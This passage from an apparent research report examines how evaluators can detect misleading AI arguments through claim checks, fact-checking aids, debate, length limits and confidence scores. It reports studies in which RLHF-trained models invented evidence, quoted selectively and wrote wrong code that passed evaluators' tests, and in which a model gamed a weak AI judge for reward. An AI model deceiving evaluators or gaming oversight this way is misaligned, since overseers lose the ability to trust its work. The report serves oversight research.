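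The third persuader is needed because an honesty rule can reduce persuasion either by removing falsehoods or by reducing the number of claims. Comparing the first two AIs shows how much the rule reduces persuasion in total. Comparing the second and third, which make the same number of claims, shows how much of that reduction comes from losing the falsehoods themselves. Comparing the AIs with the unrestricted humans then gives D for each conclusion.

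Researchers would have to include every conversation in the main analysis, even those in which the AI changed sides, and report the attempt rate separately. Otherwise their result would come from a selected group of conversations, as the 64% figure does.

The experiment would be large but feasible. In the expert contest, the comparison between the slowed and normal AI had a margin of error of about 1.4 pp, with 1,396 conversations in the slowed group. Groups of that size could detect the loss of half the AI's lead over coached debaters. Testing whether the loss differs between true and false conclusions would take about twice as many conversations. A follow-up months later would add little, because the AI's lead over the humans in the expert contest had shrunk to 1.5 pp at a similar point.

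Each position predicts a different result.

| Position | Restricted AI compared with unrestricted humans | Restricted AI compared with the AI limited to the same number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| The lead survives honesty | It makes nearly as many claims and keeps most of its lead for both conclusions. | No difference |
| The volume needs invention | It makes far fewer claims and loses much of its lead for both conclusions. | No difference |
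| It depends on the conclusion | It keeps its lead for true conclusions and loses it for false ones. | No difference for true conclusions. For false ones, it does worse if the falsehoods themselves were persuasive. |

If the restricted AI did worse than the AI with the same number of claims for both conclusions, all three positions would be wrong, because falsehoods would have persuasive power that true claims can't replace.

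Testing human persuaders under the same honesty rule would show how large the AI's lead is when the rule applies to everyone. If the rule reduces human and AI persuasiveness by the same number of points, the AI's lead will stay the same.

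## What can evaluators learn by checking an AI's claims?

An evaluator who approves an AI's report or rates its answer often can't redo the work to see whether the result is right. Training the AI on those ratings makes the problem worse, because it can learn to write wrong answers that look right. Checking claims catches some of these answers, but it only tests individual statements, and the evaluator has to judge the conclusion.

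### What five clean checks tell you

Suppose an evaluator picks five claims at random from an argument and looks each one up. If a share p of the system's claims are false, the chance that she finds no false claims is (1 − p)^5. The table applies this formula to GPT-4o's rates of false claims in the conspiracy experiments.

| Argument | False claims | Chance that five checks find nothing |
|---|---|---|
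| For the theory, allowed to lie | 26.5% | 21% |
| Against the theory, allowed to lie | 11.8% | 53% |
| For the theory, told to use only true claims | 5.9% | 74% |

(The first two rows are for the version without safeguards.)

With the five checks, an evaluator would find a falsehood in 47% of the arguments against the theories when the model could lie, but in only 26% of the arguments for them when it couldn't. Almost all the theories were false, so an evaluator who rejected every argument that failed a check would reject the true conclusions more often than the false ones.

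Five checks that find no falsehoods are still evidence about the system's accuracy. If the evaluator initially considered false-claim rates of 26.5% and 5.9% equally likely, she should now think the lower rate has a 77% chance of being correct. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one falsehood, she would need 10 checks at the higher rate and 50 at the lower one. Fifty is about as many relevant claims as GPT-4o made in four conversations.

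The formula assumes that every claim has the same chance of being false, independently of the others, and that the evaluator's lookups are always right. False claims probably cluster in some arguments. If half of a system's arguments had no false claims and 53% of the claims in the other half were false, the average would still be 26.5%, but an evaluator who checked five claims from one argument would find no false ones 51% of the time instead of 21%.

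Checking every claim removes the sampling problem, but it can't detect omissions. In the bypass example, all eight selected facts would pass, even though the full evidence points the other way. Checking could even increase the listener's error. If she had cautiously given each unchecked fact half its normal weight (multiplying the odds by √1.5 instead of 1.5), she would have been 84% confident, and confirming the facts would have raised that to 96%.

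### When a model trains on the evaluator's habits

Random checks are also harder to prepare for than the checks people usually make. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards a model for satisfying its evaluators. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages and 10 computing students to judge short programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

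After training, the models gave correct answers about as often as before, but people approved more of their wrong ones.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded for convincing arguments about similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded according to chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

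In the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and kept their arguments consistent. They also quoted the passage selectively, which made errors hard to find even for people who checked the argument against the text.

The programming task is closer to a spot check. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves, which the model had never seen. The evaluators had put in slightly more effort than they did with the untrained model, spending 558 seconds per program compared with 540. Their usual checks often missed the errors because training had favored programs that failed elsewhere.

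The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. Wen and colleagues also found that a model rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often. The imperfect reward was therefore the cause, rather than training in general. However, developers use human ratings mostly where they cannot reliably measure correctness.

### Four failures and their remedies

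An argument can mislead an evaluator in several ways, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about the others.

| Failure | Remedy | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Claim verification | People follow a fact-checking aid when it is wrong. |
| Omitted evidence | An opposing advocate, or a request for the strongest contrary evidence | The more skillful advocate may win. |
| Too many claims to check | A length limit | It removes useful explanation too. |
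| Overstated confidence | Calibrated confidence scores | People may defer to the score instead of checking. |

### Verifying claims with an AI's help

Participants in the expert contest rarely noticed false claims on their own, so an evaluator facing dozens of claims will probably want help. Another AI is the obvious source of help, and what it shows the evaluator matters a great deal.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the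 raters' majority vote.

The researchers then showed nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and gave a tenth group no help. On those 280 sentences, only the search results with the selected quotations significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who saw them did better than unaided raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% vs. 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% vs. 61.5%).

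Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. The two effects roughly canceled out.

In a later round with more practiced raters, showing quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence score made raters less accurate than they were with no help. An aid that improves beginners' judgment may therefore interfere with that of experienced evaluators.

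A fact-checker can also perform worse in use than its test results suggest. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 assessed 40 political headlines, half of them false. It identified 90% of the false headlines, but it also labeled 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. About 82% of its "false" verdicts were therefore right. If it checked a system whose claims were false only 5.9% of the time, with the same error rates, just 22% of those verdicts would be right, because there would be many more true claims to mislabel. An evaluator who relied on these verdicts would mostly penalize the system for true claims.

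Current fact-checkers should make fewer such mistakes. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) compares the headline experiment with a newer test in which people could freely question a live chatbot. In the headline experiment, ChatGPT's assessments didn't significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones. The newer test had different results, perhaps because it used recent headlines and a chatbot set up for fact-checking, but wrong verdicts swayed people in both.

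Checking claims is still the right remedy for invented evidence, because nothing else in the table tests whether a statement is true. When a claim fails a check, evaluators also have reason to be warier of the next one, as quiz takers were after a model had misled them. The evidence favors aids that show evaluators the source and let them judge the claim themselves.

### Adding an opposing advocate

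An opposing advocate has a reason to mention whatever the first left out. This is one argument for AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

Debate had a clear advantage in an early test. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI advisers could read. They chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with two debating each other. A single adviser could write 300 words per turn and each debater 150, so the judges had the same amount to read.

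The advisers could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if the words matched the text exactly. Judges could therefore trust that a verified quotation was real, but an adviser arguing for a wrong answer could still choose a misleading passage. In a debate, the opponent could quote the passage before it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an earlier human experiment with single advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

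Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one a model rated most convincing. With AI judges, this made single advisers more misleading but made debates, where an opponent argued back, more accurate.

These results depended partly on the judges' inability to read the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. Judges also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

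In another version of the test, the adviser chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people normally use AI. The adviser was just as likely to convince the judge of a wrong answer as of a right one. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Newer debate experiments with people

People in the story experiments had no prior opinion to defend. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with 34 people who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 skeptics. Each person judged several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. GPT-4o played all the advisers and could cite reference sources.

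The published averages show a gain of about 7 points from debate and a loss of about 1 point from a single adviser. Much larger changes appear when the sessions are separated by whether the single adviser was right.

| What the person heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
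| Two opposing advisers | 63% | 70% |

A single adviser moved people about as far toward the wrong answer as toward the right one. People did better with a debate than with an adviser arguing for the wrong answer, but considerably worse than with one arguing for the right answer. On these figures, they would do better with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser argued for the right answer more than about 70% of the time. The true threshold may be lower, because people would probably follow an adviser more readily if they knew it was usually right.

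The standard comparison, in which the adviser is wrong half the time, therefore favors debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 study that this makes the single adviser a weak baseline. Debate is most useful to an evaluator who has no good reason to believe the system is usually right, such as one testing whether it is.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate little-known developments in science and technology. The 507 participants each took part in one session, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. After people read a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

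The gain from debate is statistically significant, but it is less certain that debate helps more than a single adviser. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, too few to distinguish the 9-point difference in their final scores from chance. Even with the debate, people were right only slightly more often than if they had guessed at random.

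Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI is risky. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Google's small Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%.

### Can the better speaker win anyway?

An opponent can point out an omission, but the judge still has to recognize that it matters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style can override the evidence. They had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in a rhetorical style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They had told the debaters to stick to the facts of the story.

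The rewriting moved people's verdicts toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of participants could tell which side the researchers had altered. Those who could tell were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else).

The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary differences in style probably matter less. The experiment also used just four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but two of the stories may have been harder, which could explain the gap.

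Opponents can also mislead judges by inventing flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI critics help people find errors in summaries and code but sometimes report problems that don't exist, so the evaluator also has to check the critic's claims.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a less adversarial method, in which AI systems work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This method relies less on the judge's ability to resist rhetoric, but it works only if the disagreement can be reduced to such points.

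It takes less effort to ask the same AI for the strongest evidence against its answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) ran the closest test of this, showing people a model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. On questions where the model was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. When the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

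Seeing an alternative therefore didn't clearly help people catch the AI's mistakes. A system trained to persuade might also present weak contrary evidence and withhold the strongest, which an independent opponent has no reason to do. In the conspiracy experiments, a separate AI with the full text of the conversation reversed the first AI's effect, but it had been prompted to correct false claims.

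### Limiting length

A length limit directly restricts how much an AI can say. In the expert contest, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to match their message length and speed. A limit also makes it more practical for an evaluator to check every claim, since looking up 12 is much easier than looking up 37.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding whether each solution was right. When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its accuracy eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Also training the model to criticise its own solutions largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers instead of the judge's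 decisions.

In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time, because the judge favored length over substance. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors clearly.

These experiments used an AI judge and problems with definite answers, so they don't show what limit would suit a person assessing a policy report. Even with a limit, the persuader still chooses which facts to present, and in the bypass example three favorable facts were enough to mislead the listener.

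### Using confidence scores

A system's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it calls 80% certain are true. Calibration would counter persuasion that relies on saying "definitely" about a guess, and it would help an evaluator decide which claims to spend time checking.

It can work well for that second purpose. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was fairly well calibrated. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3% when they accepted its verdict on sentences where its confidence was high and used people's majority vote on the rest, and to 91.3% when those people were also given the quotations. But showing raters the confidence score along with the verdict made them follow the AI too readily when it was wrong, so even a well-calibrated score can make individual judgments worse.

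How well the method works also depends on the task. Xu and colleagues tried a similar division of labor on harder and more varied questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and gained only 0.4 points. The model often gave its wrong answers about the same confidence scores as its right ones, so the scores were a poor guide to which questions people should check.

An evaluator's confidence can also help indicate whether their judgment is right, especially after they hear both sides. In one analysis by Carro and colleagues, people who had read debates were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so most cases would still have to be decided another way.

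In the COVID-19 experiment, debate left people with more accurate confidence than a single adviser did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than always saying 50%.

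### What a persuasion test should report

The same COVID-19 sessions show why an evaluator needs to know more than the average persuasive effect. When people ended up agreeing with the single adviser, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 49% overall, so their agreement was very little evidence that it was right.

A test that reported the following measures would be much more useful to evaluators.

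| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Persuasive effect toward true and false conclusions, separately | If the two are similar, being convinced is weak evidence that the conclusion is true. |
| Number of claims | It determines how much an evaluator would have to check. |
| Claim accuracy | It determines how often a lookup would find an error. |
| Omitted contrary evidence | Checking the stated claims can't detect it. |
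| Attempt rate | A small effect may only mean that the model didn't argue its side. |
| The same measures for human persuaders | Without them, nobody can tell whether the AI's errors and omissions are unusual. |

A high accuracy score alone is weak evidence that an AI hasn't misled people. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o under the truth constraint and GPT-5.2 both made few false claims, but GPT-4o usually promoted the theories, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them.

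A large persuasive effect is weak evidence of deception, because a system can also persuade people with good arguments. Standard GPT-4o was about equally persuasive for and against conspiracy theories, although it made far more false claims when it argued for them. In Khan and colleagues' debates, models were more persuasive to AI judges when they defended the right answer. A system that persuades people more than its rivals do might be better at lying, or it might know more.

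Omitted evidence is the hardest of these measures to collect. Researchers could list the important facts on both sides of each question before the test and count how many from each side the model mentions. In the bypass example, they would count all eight favorable facts and none of the 12 unfavorable ones. They could also have the model argue the opposite side and look for true claims that appear only in that argument. This would take less work, but it would miss anything the model doesn't know.

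Either method requires someone to decide which facts matter, and people may disagree, as Liang and colleagues' raters did about paltering. A published list of facts would at least let others see and dispute what the researchers had counted.

Evaluators should check human persuaders' claims and omissions by the same method they use for the AI's, as well as measuring how persuasive the humans are. If 6% of an AI's claims are false, that is a reason to prefer a human adviser whose rate is 1%, but not one whose rate is 20%.
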